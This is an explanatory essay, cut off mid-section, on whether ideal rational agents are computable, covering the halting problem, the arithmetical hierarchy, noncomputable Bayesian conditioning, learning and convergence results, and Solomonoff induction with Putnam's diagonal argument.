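# Are Ideal Rational Agents Computable or Only Proven to Exist?

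## What do "computable" and "proven to exist" mean for an ideal agent?

Theories of rationality describe ideal agents, imagined reasoners that hold consistent beliefs, revise them correctly when evidence arrives, and choose the best action those beliefs support. Economists, statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists use such agents as standards for judging real people and programs. Whether any program could produce an ideal agent's beliefs and actions is a separate question in computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what programs can and cannot do with unlimited time and memory.

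The usual ideal agent starts from a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and the prior gives each possibility 1/2. The agent revises these probabilities using *conditional probability*, where the probability of A given B is the probability of A and B together divided by the probability of B. Under this prior, the probability that the first toss lands heads is 3/4, and the probability that the coin is two-headed and the first toss lands heads is 1/2. After one head, the probability that the coin is two-headed rises to 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3.

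*Expected utility* connects beliefs to choices. A utility is a number for how good the agent considers an outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a bet wins 1 on heads and loses 3 on tails. Before any toss, the probability of heads is 3/4, so the bet's expected utility is 3/4 − 3/4 = 0 and the agent is indifferent. After one head, the probability of another is 5/6, so the expected utility is 5/6 − 3/6 = 1/3 and the agent should bet. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, derived the rule of maximizing expected utility. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) still uses it as the standard of rational play.

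Pencil and paper are enough to work out the coin example, but not when the prior covers infinitely many hypotheses, or when the hypotheses are programs or other agents reasoning about this one.

### Programs that never halt

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing gave an exact model of calculation, now called a Turing machine, which follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols, one at a time, on an unlimited tape. Ordinary programming languages can compute exactly what Turing machines can, so this section uses "program" for both. A program may eventually halt or run forever. The *halting problem* is to write one program that takes any program and any input, and always reports correctly whether that program will halt on that input.

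Nobody can write a program that correctly decides, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Geroch and Hartle (2018) give a short, plain proof in *Computability and Physical Theories*. Suppose there were such a program, X. We could use it to build another program, P, which takes a text S and runs X on the question "does program S halt on input S?" If X prints "halts", P goes into an endless loop, and if X prints "does not halt", P halts. Suppose P runs on its own text. If P halts, X must have printed "does not halt", and if P loops, X must have printed "halts". X is wrong either way, so X cannot exist. This is a *diagonal argument*, a proof that defeats a predictor by building a case that does the opposite of what it predicts.

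### The levels

A real number is *computable* if some program, given any margin of error, prints a fraction within that margin of the number and halts. The number π is computable in this sense. Wyeth and colleagues call such numbers "estimable" and use "computable" only for exact output. If a program can only approximate the expected utilities of two actions, it cannot confirm that they are exactly equal at any finite precision, so an agent with computable beliefs may still face choices that no program can settle by comparing values.

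A number is *lower semicomputable* if some program prints an endless sequence of fractions that only rise and that converge to the number. It is *limit-computable* if the fractions converge to it but may go up and down. Neither definition requires a bound on the remaining error. Both also apply to functions, such as the one that maps an agent's history to its next prediction. In that case, a single program takes any history as input and prints the fractions for the corresponding prediction.

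The halting problem gives a number that a program can approach from below but cannot compute. If all programs that take no input are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, this number, H, is the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over every n whose program halts. To approach H, a program works in stages. At stage s, it runs the first s programs for s steps each and adds up 2⁻ⁿ for those that have halted. If only programs 2, 3 and 5 have halted by stage 1,000, the estimate is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32, or about 0.406, and H is at least that large. Program 1 is still running and may never halt, but if it does, even at stage ten billion, it will add 1/2 to the estimate.

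No cleverer method could bound the error, because anyone who could compute H could solve the halting problem. To learn whether program n halts, one would compute H closely enough to recognize a stage at which the estimate is less than 2⁻ⁿ below H. If program n halted after that stage, it would add 2⁻ⁿ and push the estimate above H, which is impossible. So if program n has not halted by then, it never will. No program can approach H from above either, because the upper and lower estimates would together bound the error and make H computable.

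A program can approach H from below, which gives guaranteed lower bounds. Some limit-computable numbers can't be approached by any program from below or above, and a diagonal argument produces one. Take every program that prints fractions, and track both the largest and the smallest fraction it has printed so far, keeping both values between 0 and 1. List the numbers that these values approach. The list includes every number between 0 and 1 that any program can approach from one side. Now define a number D whose nth decimal digit is 6 if the nth digit of the nth number on the list is 3, and 3 otherwise. D differs from every number on the list, so no program approaches it from below or above.

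A program can still make successive guesses at D. At each stage, it takes the current estimate for each number on the list and writes a 3 or a 6 accordingly. Because each estimate moves in only one direction, its nth digit can change only finitely many times, so every digit of the guess for D eventually settles. Until then, a digit may switch between 3 and 6, and an observer can't tell whether it has switched for the last time.

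Some objects are not even limit computable. The *arithmetical hierarchy* ranks them, and *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses it to measure how far an ideal agent is from being computable. A set of numbers is Sigma-1 (written Σ₁) if a number belongs to it exactly when a statement of the form "there is a k such that ..." is true, where a program can check the part after "such that". The set of halting programs is Sigma-1 because a program halts exactly when there is a step at which it stops. Sigma-2 statements have the form "there is a k such that for every m ...", and each higher level adds another phrase, alternating between "there is" and "for every". The Pi levels start with "for every" instead. For example, "this program halts on every input" is Pi-2 because it means that for every input there is a step at which the program stops. A set is Delta-n if it is both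 Sigma-n and Pi-n.

The earlier definitions fit on this ladder. A number is lower semicomputable when the fractions below it form a Sigma-1 set, and limit-computable objects are at level Delta-2. The levels can also be described using *oracles*, imagined devices that answer questions a program could not answer by itself. With an oracle for the halting problem, a program could compute any limit-computable object. It still could not solve the halting problem for programs that use the same oracle, because the diagonal argument applies to them unchanged. Geroch and Hartle imagine the programming language Fortran with an added instruction to run a loop infinitely many times and then continue. A program in this "super-Fortran" could determine which ordinary Fortran programs halt, but not which super-Fortran programs do.

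Leike and Hutter describe a program for a limit-computable function as an anytime algorithm. It can be stopped at any moment, and its current answer will be close to the correct one if it has run long enough, but there is no way to know whether it has. Ordinary programs cannot approximate functions beyond the limit-computable ones, so Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal agent must be at least limit-computable to guide practical research. How useful such an approximation is when its rate of convergence is unknown remains in dispute.

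### Computable objects and constructive proofs

Whether an ideal agent is computable is a separate question from whether the proof that it exists is *constructive*, meaning that one can extract from the proof a method for finding the agent. The two questions are easy to confuse, but neither property implies the other.

H has a completely explicit definition but is not computable. Geroch and Hartle stress that computability is a property of the number, however it is presented. For example, they alter their version of the halting sum by dividing each program's term by the number of steps the program takes to halt. The altered sum is computable, even though working out its terms one by one seems to require solving the halting problem. A program that has not halted within 1,000 steps can contribute at most a thousandth of its original term, so one can run the first ten programs for 1,000 steps,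 ignore the rest, and be within 1/100 of the answer.

The converse case is a computable function whose program nobody can identify. Let f(n) be "yes" if the decimal expansion of π contains n sevens in a row, and "no" otherwise. Either π contains runs of sevens of every length, and f(n) is always "yes", or there is a longest run, of some length N, and f(n) is "yes" for n up to N and "no" for larger n. A one-line program computes f in the first case, and for each possible N another one-line program computes it in the second. One of these programs is correct, so f is computable, but nobody knows which one it is.

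Searching the digits will not settle the question in practice. *Intuitionism* (2021) gives the example of a run of 99 nines, which anyone patient enough to keep calculating would eventually reach if it exists, whereas showing that there is none would take mathematical ingenuity. In random digits, a particular run of 99 turns up about once in 10⁹⁹ places, and the record calculation of π, from the end of 2025, reached 314 trillion digits, or about 3 × 10¹⁴. A proof that π is *normal*, meaning that every block of k digits occurs with frequency 10⁻ᵏ, would settle the question, since f would then always be "yes". Razeto and Rossi (2026), in *Can π generate itself?*, ran statistical tests on all 314 trillion digits and found no bias, but they point out that no such test is a proof and that no proof is known. According to *On the normality of the concatenated Fibonacci constant* (2026), nobody has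 proved π normal in any base.

The argument that f is computable is therefore sound by ordinary logic, but it doesn't help anyone compute f. Intuitionists would reject it because they accept only constructive proofs. *Intuitionism* explains that, on their view, someone who offers a proof of "P or Q" should be able to produce a proof of P or a proof of Q. They would also object to H, since nothing bounds the error of its approximations. Classical mathematicians accept H because a rising sequence that stays below 1 must have a limit.

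An object can also lack both a program that computes it and a definition that picks it out. There are more real numbers than programs, so most real numbers are noncomputable. This argument proves that noncomputable numbers exist without identifying one. Wyeth and colleagues apply the argument to agents. If an agent observes nothing and chooses 0 or 1 at every step forever, its strategy is an infinite string of zeros and ones. Each string can be read as a real number between 0 and 1 in binary, so almost all such strategies are noncomputable.

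### One program for every case

The function f shows how little it can mean to call something computable. For a single yes-or-no question it means nothing, because some program always prints the right answer. Geroch and Hartle note, when Fermat's last theorem was still unproved, that a program that correctly printed whether it was true already existed. One program prints "true" and another prints "false", and one of the two had to be correct, even though nobody had proved which.

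The same goes for halting. For each program, one of two trivial programs gives the correct verdict, but there is no *uniform algorithm*, a single program that solves every instance. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, state the distinction for a sequence of sets: it is computable uniformly in n when a single program, given n and k, determines whether k is in the nth set. Geroch and Hartle compare the halting problem to a job in which an employer keeps handing over programs and asking whether they halt. A clever idea may settle any given case, but no routine procedure settles them all.

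For ideal agents, ignoring uniformity can make a hard problem look trivial. Leike and Hutter give an example from AIXI, an ideal agent that maximizes expected reward under a prior over an enormous class of possible environments. If the agent's lifetime is fixed in advance and there are finitely many possible actions and observations, only finitely many policies differ within that lifetime, and a finite table can store the best of them. The best policy is therefore trivially computable, but this doesn't help anyone work out what the table contains. For this reason, Leike and Hutter consider the function that takes a lifetime and returns an optimal policy.

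### Where pure existence comes from

Most proofs that show an ideal agent exists, but not how to find it, rely on a few theorems and one axiom. A *fixed-point theorem* guarantees that a suitable function maps some input to itself (for example, prices at which no trader wants to trade), but the proof often doesn't locate that input. *Compactness* guarantees that an infinite sequence of points in a suitable set (for example, a closed and bounded region of space) has a convergent subsequence, without indicating which terms to keep. A *minimax theorem* shows that if there is a good reply to each of the opponent's strategies, then one randomized strategy does well against them all, but the proof need not construct that strategy. The *axiom of choice* states that for any collection of non-empty sets, some function picks one member from each, even when nobody can state a rule for picking.

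None of these makes an object noncomputable. A proof of this kind does not establish how computable the object is, and a later proof may place it anywhere on the following scale.

| Level | What an ordinary program can deliver | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | An answer within any margin of error requested | π |
| Lower semicomputable | A floor that rises toward the answer, with no ceiling | H |
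| Limit-computable | Guesses that converge, with no sign of when they are close | D |
| Higher in the hierarchy | No convergent guesses without an oracle | The set of programs that halt on every input |
| Existence proof only | Nothing, until someone proves more | A fixed point that nobody has located |

Establishing an object's exact level takes two proofs. The first gives a procedure, with or without an oracle, to show that the object is no higher than a certain level. The second shows that it is no lower, usually by a diagonal argument or by using the object to solve a problem already known to be hard. For H, the stage-by-stage program gives the upper bound and the reduction to the halting problem gives the lower bound. For an agent, both proofs should concern the uniform task, in which a single program receives whatever history the agent has seen and must return its belief or action.

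## Can a Bayesian update always be computed?

When the evidence can take only finitely many values, updating a belief takes one division, as with the coin that was either fair or two-headed, where dividing 1/2 by 3/4 gave 2/3. A program can do this even if it can only approximate the probabilities. It refines its approximation of the denominator until it finds a positive lower bound, then divides as accurately as requested. If the denominator were zero, the program would search forever, since no approximation can show that a number is exactly zero. Ackerman and colleagues prove that a single program can update on any observation from a list of values, as long as each value has positive probability and a program can tell the values apart. They also describe *rejection sampling*, which simulates the whole situation repeatedly until a run matches the observation, then keeps that run. For the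 coin, it repeats both the choice of coin and the toss until a toss lands heads, and the coin it keeps is two-headed with probability 2/3. Both methods need a computable prior, and the universal prior of Solomonoff induction is not computable.

### Observations with probability zero

The division fails when the observation can be any real number. If a spinner's pointer can stop anywhere between 0 and 1, it stops at exactly 0.3 with probability zero, and the ratio becomes 0/0.

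One remedy is to condition on a small interval and shrink it. Suppose the spinner is equally likely to be fair or biased, and the biased one stops below x with probability x². The fair spinner stops between 0.30 and 0.31 with probability 0.01, and the biased one with probability 0.31² − 0.30² = 0.0061. If the spinner stops in that interval, it is biased with probability 0.0061/0.0161, or about 0.379. An interval a tenth as wide gives 0.3754, and the probability approaches 0.375 as the interval shrinks.

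Such a limit does not always exist. *Conditional probabilities and van Lambalgen theorem revisited* (Bauwens, Shen and Takahashi, 2016) describes a computable distribution on a square for which, at one value of the first coordinate, the ratio keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3 as the interval shrinks. But for any computable distribution, the values where the limit does not exist have total probability zero.

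Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its axioms in 1933, defined conditional probability without a limit. For an event A and an observed variable X, he allowed any function f that satisfies

P(A and X in B) = ∫_B f(x) P_X(dx)

for every set B of possible values, where P_X is the distribution of X. In words, adding up f over B, with each value weighted by its probability, must give the probability that A happens and X falls in B. The Radon–Nikodym theorem guarantees that such a function exists, but it gives no general recipe for calculating one. It does not even fix f at a single point. Changing f(0.3) from 0.375 to 0.9 alters none of these sums, because the value 0.3 has probability zero. Mathematicians call the competing functions *versions*.

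Continuity can settle which version to use. Suppose two versions are continuous at a point and every interval around that point has positive probability. If they differed at the point, one would be larger throughout some small interval, and their sums over that interval would differ, which the definition of a version rules out. So they agree at the point, and the update has one natural answer there.

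An update algorithm would take as input a program that simulates the joint distribution of X and the unknown quantity Y by reading coin flips and printing digits of both. Ackerman and colleagues call the variables computable if such a program exists, even if it fails on a set of coin-flip sequences with total probability zero. The standard textbook distributions all qualify. People also write such programs in probabilistic programming languages, which are meant to compute conditional probabilities automatically, so the designers of these languages had a practical reason to want a universal update algorithm.

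### An update that jumps everywhere

A program that reads an observation digit by digit must output an approximate answer after finitely many digits. It outputs the same approximation for every observation that begins with those digits, so a computable function must be continuous.

The first counterexample from Ackerman and colleagues violates this requirement at every point. A fair coin determines how a number X between 0 and 1 is chosen. On heads, X comes from a fixed list of the rationals in that range, with probability 1/2 for the first, 1/4 for the second, and so on. On tails, X is chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. An observer sees only X and wants the probability of heads. The uniform choice yields a rational number with probability zero, so the answer is 1 if X is rational and 0 if X is irrational. An observer who has read 0.3333 does not know whether the threes go on forever, and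 reading a million more threes would not settle it. Using another version of the conditional probability does not help either. Every version equals 1 at every rational, since each rational has positive probability, and 0 at almost every irrational.

A program can still come close on average. Suppose it answers 1 within intervals of total length 1/1000 around the first ten rationals on the list, and 0 elsewhere. It can be wrong only if the number is a later rational, which has probability 1/2048, or an irrational inside one of the intervals, which has probability at most 1/2000. The average error is therefore below 1/1000, and covering more rationals with intervals of smaller total length can make it arbitrarily small.

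An older negative result about learning has the same source. In 1988 Daniel Osherson, Michael Stob and Scott Weinstein studied a computable Bayesian learner that sees random draws from an unknown set and names the set with the highest conditional probability. They proved that this learner can fail to identify a set that another program identifies in the limit. Daniel Roy later found that the conditional distribution in their construction, given the whole sequence of draws, is discontinuous everywhere.

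### A tiny change in the prior can change everything

Ackerman and colleagues also show that no single algorithm can compute the update even for just those joint distributions whose updates vary continuously with the observation, because the update depends discontinuously on the joint distribution itself.

A tiny change to any joint distribution of X and Y can make the update on X = 0.3 give any desired answer. The distribution can first be replaced with a very close one that consists of finitely many points, none of them at X = 0.3. Moving a millionth of the probability onto the line X = 0.3, spread over the values of Y in the desired proportions, hardly changes the joint distribution. But after the observation X = 0.3, only that millionth counts, so the update gives exactly those proportions. Approximations of the joint distribution, however close, therefore give a program no information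 about the update at that point. Narrow bumps in a smooth density would have the same effect as the added points.

The same trick also works against software with a more modest aim. Consider an analysis program that reads the code for a joint distribution and prints only true facts about its update at a given point, though it may print nothing. For every computable distribution, Ackerman and colleagues construct code on which the analysis program never prints anything. They use the *recursion theorem*, Stephen Kleene's result that a program can make use of its own text. The new code prints better and better approximations to the original distribution while running the analysis program on itself. If the analysis program ever printed a fact, the code would switch to a nearby distribution that fits the approximations printed so far but makes the fact false. Since the analysis program never prints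 a falsehood, it prints nothing about this code, so the code never switches and describes the original distribution.

### Hiding halting times in digits

These arguments rule out a single algorithm that computes updates for every computable distribution. The central theorem of Ackerman and colleagues is stronger, showing that some computable distributions have no update program at all. They construct a computable pair of variables, a whole number N and a real number X between 0 and 1, for which no program can compute the probabilities of N given X.

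All programs are numbered from 0, and N is the number of a randomly chosen program, equal to n with probability (4/5) × 5⁻ⁿ. X is then generated one binary digit at a time, with places also numbered from 0. To produce digit k, program N is run for k steps. If it halts at exactly step k, the digit is 1 with probability 1/3. Otherwise, the digit is a fair coin flip. For example, if N = 7 and program 7 halts at step 4, digit 4 of X is biased and all the others are fair.

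Each digit can be computed by running program N for finitely many steps, without determining whether N ever halts, so the joint distribution is computable. If N never halts, all the digits are fair and X is uniform.

Now suppose an observer sees X = x and wants to know which program N picked. Bayes' rule gives

P(N = n | X = x) = p(x | n) P(N = n) / q(x),

where p(x | n) is the density of X when N = n, and q(x) is the sum of p(x | m) P(N = m) over all programs m. The density is 1 if program n never halts. If it halts at step k, the density is 4/3 where digit k of x is 0, and 2/3 where that digit is 1. Let aₘ be three times the density for program m. Then aₘ is 3 if program m never halts, and 2 or 4 if it does, and

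q(x) = (4/15) × (a₀ + a₁/5 + a₂/25 + …).

The base-5 digits of the sum in brackets show which programs halt. For example, suppose program 0 halts at step 2, program 1 never halts, program 2 halts at step 5, and x begins 0.101100 in binary. Since x has a 1 at place 2 and a 0 at place 5, the sum begins 2.34 in base 5.

A rough approximation of the sum is enough to determine each digit. The terms after a₀ add up to between 1/2 and 1, so the sum lies between 2.5 and 3 if a₀ is 2, between 3.5 and 4 if it is 3, and between 4.5 and 5 if it is 4. Subtracting a₀ and multiplying by 5 gives a sum of the same form that starts with a₁, so the same method finds each later digit.

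So anyone who could compute even one of the updates, such as the probability that N = 0 given X = x, could solve the halting problem. The numerator in Bayes' rule depends only on the halting time of program 0, so a program with that one fact built in can compute it. Dividing the numerator by the update gives q(x), which is enough to determine which programs halt.

This procedure needs a value of x, and the update program may fail at some values. We can avoid this problem by using coin flips to generate x and following all possible sequences of flips until sequences with a combined probability above 1/2 give the same verdict on a particular program. That verdict is correct because almost every x leads to the right one. Ackerman and colleagues finish the proof differently, by comparing the sizes of sets of x. They also prove that, on any set of observations with probability above 5/6, no program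 can compute the update or even approach it from below or from above.

The update in this example is continuous except at fractions whose denominators are powers of 2. Yet, unlike in the example with rational and irrational numbers, no program can achieve an arbitrarily small average error. An oracle for the halting problem would make the update computable with probability one, so it is limit-computable but not computable. Ackerman and colleagues plot a similar joint distribution and note that a region that looks uniform at one resolution may have a pattern at a finer one. Deciding whether the region is uniform amounts to solving the halting problem.

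Their last construction removes the remaining jumps. From the halting step onward, X copies its digits from a new variable whose density varies smoothly between 4/3 and 2/3. On three quarters of the interval the density still equals exactly 4/3 or 2/3, which is enough to recover the halting times. Even though the update is now continuous everywhere and its probabilities are infinitely differentiable, no program computes it on any set of observations with probability above 11/12.

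### Simpler counterexamples and an exact ranking

Bauwens and colleagues get a noncomputable update with a simpler construction. Let α be a noncomputable number, such as the halting sum H, that a program approaches from below through fractions a₁, a₂ and so on. They start with a uniform distribution on a square, with the observation x on the horizontal axis and the unknown y on the vertical axis. They then move all the probability below height α sideways onto vertical segments. Everything below a₁ goes to the left edge. The slice between a₁ and a₂ goes in equal halves to segments at x = 0 and x = 1/2, the next slice goes to four evenly spaced segments, and so on.

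The new distribution is computable. To find the probability of a column 1/2ⁿ wide, or of part of one, a program needs only the first n fractions, because all later slides stay within the column. But at any x without a segment, nothing remains below α, so y is uniform between α and 1. Its density there is 1/(1 − α), which no program can compute. An observer gets this same noncomputable update with probability 1 − α. This construction is simpler than the smoothed one, but its update does not vary continuously with x.

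A point is *Martin-Löf random* for a distribution if it passes every statistical test that a program can carry out. Van Lambalgen's theorem says that when x and y are independent, the pair (x, y) is random exactly when x is random and y is random even for tests that can consult x. Bauwens and colleagues use the distribution above to show that this equivalence can fail when x and y are dependent and y is tested against the updated distribution given x. If α is random, some pair (x, α) is random for the joint distribution, but α is not random for the updated distribution given x, because it is an endpoint of the interval from α to 1. Hayato Takahashi proved that the equivalence holds whenever a program that can consult x can compute the update.

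A *disintegration* maps each observation to an updated distribution. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2015), in *On Computability and Disintegration*, determine how hard it is to find one when the joint distribution has a unique continuous disintegration. They compare problems by *Weihrauch reducibility*, under which one problem reduces to another if a program can translate every instance of the first into an instance of the second, and translate the answer back. By this measure, finding the disintegration is exactly as hard as finding the limit of a convergent sequence whose rate of convergence is unknown.

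Their proof that it is at least this hard assigns each program m two hypotheses, with prior probability 2⁻ᵐ⁻² each. If program m never halts, the observation z is uniform between 0 and 1 under both hypotheses. If it halts at step k, z has density 1 + cos(2ᵏ⁺¹πz) under the first and 1 − cos(2ᵏ⁺¹πz) under the second. A late halting time produces a very fine cosine wave, which averages out over any coarser interval, so a program can compute the joint distribution without determining whether the wave is there. But at z = 0 the cosine equals 1 however fine the wave is. Given z = 0, the first hypothesis for program 0 has probability 1/2 if the program halts and 1/4 if it does not.

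The other direction is proved by conditioning on smaller and smaller neighborhoods of the observation. Because the continuous version exists, every sensible way of shrinking the neighborhood leads to the same limit. An oracle that can find limits can therefore find a neighborhood small enough for the required accuracy. This makes updates of this kind always limit-computable, and no stronger guarantee holds in general.

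### When updates are computable

Statisticians nevertheless routinely compute updates on continuous data, usually with Bayes' rule and a formula for the density of the observation given the unknown quantity. Ackerman and colleagues prove that this works when the density is positive, bounded and computable, because a program can then approximate both integrals in Bayes' rule and divide. The density in the halting construction is positive and never exceeds 4/3, so it cannot be computable.

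Measurement noise can supply the missing density. Suppose an instrument reports X = U + E, where U is the true value and E is an error independent of U and of everything else the agent wants to learn about. If E has a bounded computable density, a program can compute the update given X, even if no program can compute the update given U. This works because the density of the reading x given the true value u is the density of the error at x − u, however complicated the distribution of U is. Fine structure in that distribution affects the answer only through averages over nearby values, which are computable.

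In the example with rational and irrational numbers, suppose 1/2 is the first rational on the list and the instrument adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.01. The error's density at zero is about 39.9. Heads followed by the choice of 1/2 therefore contributes 1/2 × 1/2 × 39.9, or about 10, to the probability density of a 0.5 reading, while tails contributes about 0.5. The other rationals can only increase the contribution from heads, so the probability of heads is at least 0.95. A reading near 0.5001 gives almost the same result, whether it is rational or irrational.

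In the constructions above, the noisy update approaches the noiseless one as the error shrinks. But no program can work out how small the error must be for a given accuracy, because such a program would make the noiseless update computable. The error's density must also be computable. Being able to simulate the error does not guarantee this, but it is guaranteed if the error's cumulative distribution is computable and twice continuously differentiable.

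Rounding has a similar effect. An instrument with a six-digit display has finitely many possible readings, so any reading that can occur has positive probability and the agent can update by division. The impossibility theorems apply to an agent that receives exact real numbers, or whose answer must hold as the number of digits grows without limit.

A Bayesian update can also be computed when the observations are exchangeable and a program can simulate them. A sequence of observations is *exchangeable* if changing their order does not change their joint probability, as with tosses of a coin of unknown bias. Bruno de Finetti proved that such observations behave like independent draws from a single unknown distribution. Cameron Freer and Daniel Roy showed how to turn any program that simulates an exchangeable sequence into one that computes the updated beliefs about that distribution. Their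 method covers many models with infinitely many parameters, often ones where no conditional density exists.

### Does a computable Bayesian learn the truth?

An agent that can compute every update may still want to know whether its beliefs are approaching the truth. Paul Lévy proved that, with probability one under the agent's own prior, its estimate of a quantity converges to the true value as data accumulate. His theorem does not identify the data sequences for which the estimate converges.

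Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, do so for computable priors. They consider only disintegrations that satisfy strong computability conditions, which excludes the counterexamples above. Their result covers non-negative quantities that a program can approximate from below and whose average under the prior is computable. The agent's estimates of all such quantities converge to the truth exactly when the data are *Schnorr random*, a slightly weaker condition than Martin-Löf randomness. These estimates can therefore fail to converge only on data that an effective test would classify as atypical under the agent's prior.

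Less is known about how fast the estimates converge. For each quantity, a program that can consult the whole infinite data sequence can compute how many observations are enough for any given accuracy. For some Schnorr random sequences, a program without that access can do this too, but those sequences have total probability zero under the fair-coin prior. The question is open for the rest. If the averages need only be finite, Huttegger and colleagues construct cases in which, for every suitably random sequence, the estimate of some quantity converges at no computable rate. Their proof again encodes the halting problem.

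Computable updating also does not guarantee that an agent will learn a particular truth. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency*, study an agent that observes independent draws of whole numbers and tries to learn their distribution. They find computable priors under which the agent learns every distribution that is Schnorr random relative to the prior but fails to learn some computable distribution. Such a distribution has a simple description but is atypical under the prior. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) characterizes random data by whether agents with different computable priors come to forecast the next observation similarly.

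### Computable but too slow

When there are finitely many possibilities, a program can always compute the update, but it may take far too long. A table of probabilities for 50 yes-or-no variables has 2⁵⁰ entries, or about 10¹⁵. A *Bayesian network* stores such a distribution compactly as a graph, in which each variable has a small table that depends on only a few others. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact updating in these networks is *NP-hard*. If a method could always do it in polynomial time, there would be one for every problem in the class NP, such as finding values that make a logical formula true.

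This is because we can encode the formula as a network with a fair coin for each of its n variables, a node for each logical operation, and a final node for whether the formula is true. The probability that the final node is true is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, so computing it exactly shows whether the formula has a solution.

Approximation is also hard, as Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993. If a fast method could estimate any conditional probability with an error below 1/2, it could be used to find a solution to the formula quickly, provided one exists. The procedure conditions on the formula being true and estimates the probability that the first variable is true. If the estimate is at least 1/2, the actual probability is above 0, so some solution makes the variable true. If the estimate is lower, the actual probability is below 1, so some solution makes it false. The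 procedure fixes the variable at that value and repeats the step for the next one. After n rounds, it has found a solution. The logical operations in this network have conditional probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. In 1997 Dagum and Luby gave an approximation method that is provably fast on networks without such extreme values.

Those theorems concern the worst case, but cryptography suggests that some updates are hard for typical observations too. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to reverse on most of its outputs. If an agent sees only the output of such a function applied to a random 256-bit string, its updated distribution is uniform over the strings that produce that output, so sampling from it means reversing the function. Ackerman and colleagues point out that this makes sampling from the update infeasible if one-way functions exist, as modern cryptography assumes. Rejection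 sampling would still work in principle, but if only one string produced the output, it would need about 10⁷⁷ attempts on average.

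## How close to computable is Solomonoff induction?

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, proposed a prior for an agent that sees a sequence of bits and gives a probability for each bit before it appears. The agent assumes almost nothing about the bits except that some program could have generated them. Solomonoff induction is Bayesian updating from this prior. If a prior is computable, updating on each bit takes only a division.

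### A mixture of all computable measures

A *measure* μ assigns each finite string x the probability μ(x) that the sequence begins with x. The empty string has probability 1, and μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). After x, the measure predicts a 1 with conditional probability μ(x1)/μ(x). There are only countably many programs, so the computable measures form a list μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on. Solomonoff's simplest proposal gives each of them a positive weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and mixes them:

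ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

The mixture has a strong guarantee on its *log loss*. A forecaster who gave probability p to the bit that occurred loses −log₂ p bits, which is 0 if p was 1, 1 if p was 1/2 and 2 if p was 1/4. Conditional probabilities multiply along a sequence, so a measure μ's total loss on x is −log₂ μ(x). Since wᵢμᵢ(x) is one of the terms in the sum, ξ(x) is at least wᵢμᵢ(x), a property called *dominance*. Taking logarithms, the mixture loses at most −log₂ wᵢ bits more than μᵢ does. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls the excess loss *regret* and stresses that the bound holds on every sequence, whatever produced it. A measure with weight 1/1000 can therefore beat the mixture by at most 10 bits, however many predictions they make. If one of the μᵢ generates the data, the mixture's predictions converge to the correct probabilities with probability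 one.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The mixture would be computable if a program could print the list of computable measures. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first twenty terms would give ξ(x) to within a millionth.

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's search for a formal rule of inductive inference. Putnam held that such a rule should be computable and should eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no rule does both. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor then incurs a loss of at least one bit at every step. But the sequence is computable because the predictor is, so some other program predicts it with no loss.

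A program that can only approximate the predictor's probabilities may never confirm that 0 and 1 are equally likely, but it can find a bit whose probability is below 0.51. When that bit comes next, the predictor's log loss is at least 0.97 bits.

*Laplace's rule of succession* is a good predictor to try this on. After n bits, k of them ones, it gives the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being a 1. If the construction chooses 1 whenever there is a tie, the sequence starts like this:

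| Position | Probability of a 1 | Bit chosen | Loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.58 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 0 | 1.32 | 4.91 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 | 5.91 |
| 6 | 4/7 | 0 | 1.22 | 7.13 |
| 7 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 | 8.13 |
| 8 | 5/9 | 0 | 1.17 | 9.30 |

The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule is 10101010…, about the easiest pattern after a constant one. Over 1,000 bits the rule loses about 1,005 bits, which is worse than guessing 1/2 every time. This test may seem unfair, since the rule was designed for independent draws, such as tosses of a coin of unknown bias. If we patch it by giving half the weight to Laplace's rule and half to a program that predicts strict alternation, the new predictor loses at most 1 bit on the alternating sequence. But it is still computable, and the construction now produces 01101010….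 The opening 0, which had probability 1/4, rules out the alternating program and leaves only Laplace's rule. The same construction defeats any further computable patch.

No computable predictor learns every computable sequence. The mixture ξ learns them all, so ξ is not computable and no program can list the computable measures. Such a program would have to determine which candidates halt on every string, which is a Pi-2 question.

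### A class that contains its own best member

Ordinary functions have the same problem, with a well-known remedy. No program can list exactly the functions that programs compute on every input, because the diagonal function, "one more than the nth function's value at n", would be such a function and would be missing from the list. But a program can list all programs, including those that sometimes run forever. The diagonal function can then be on the list without contradiction, since the nth program may have no value at n.

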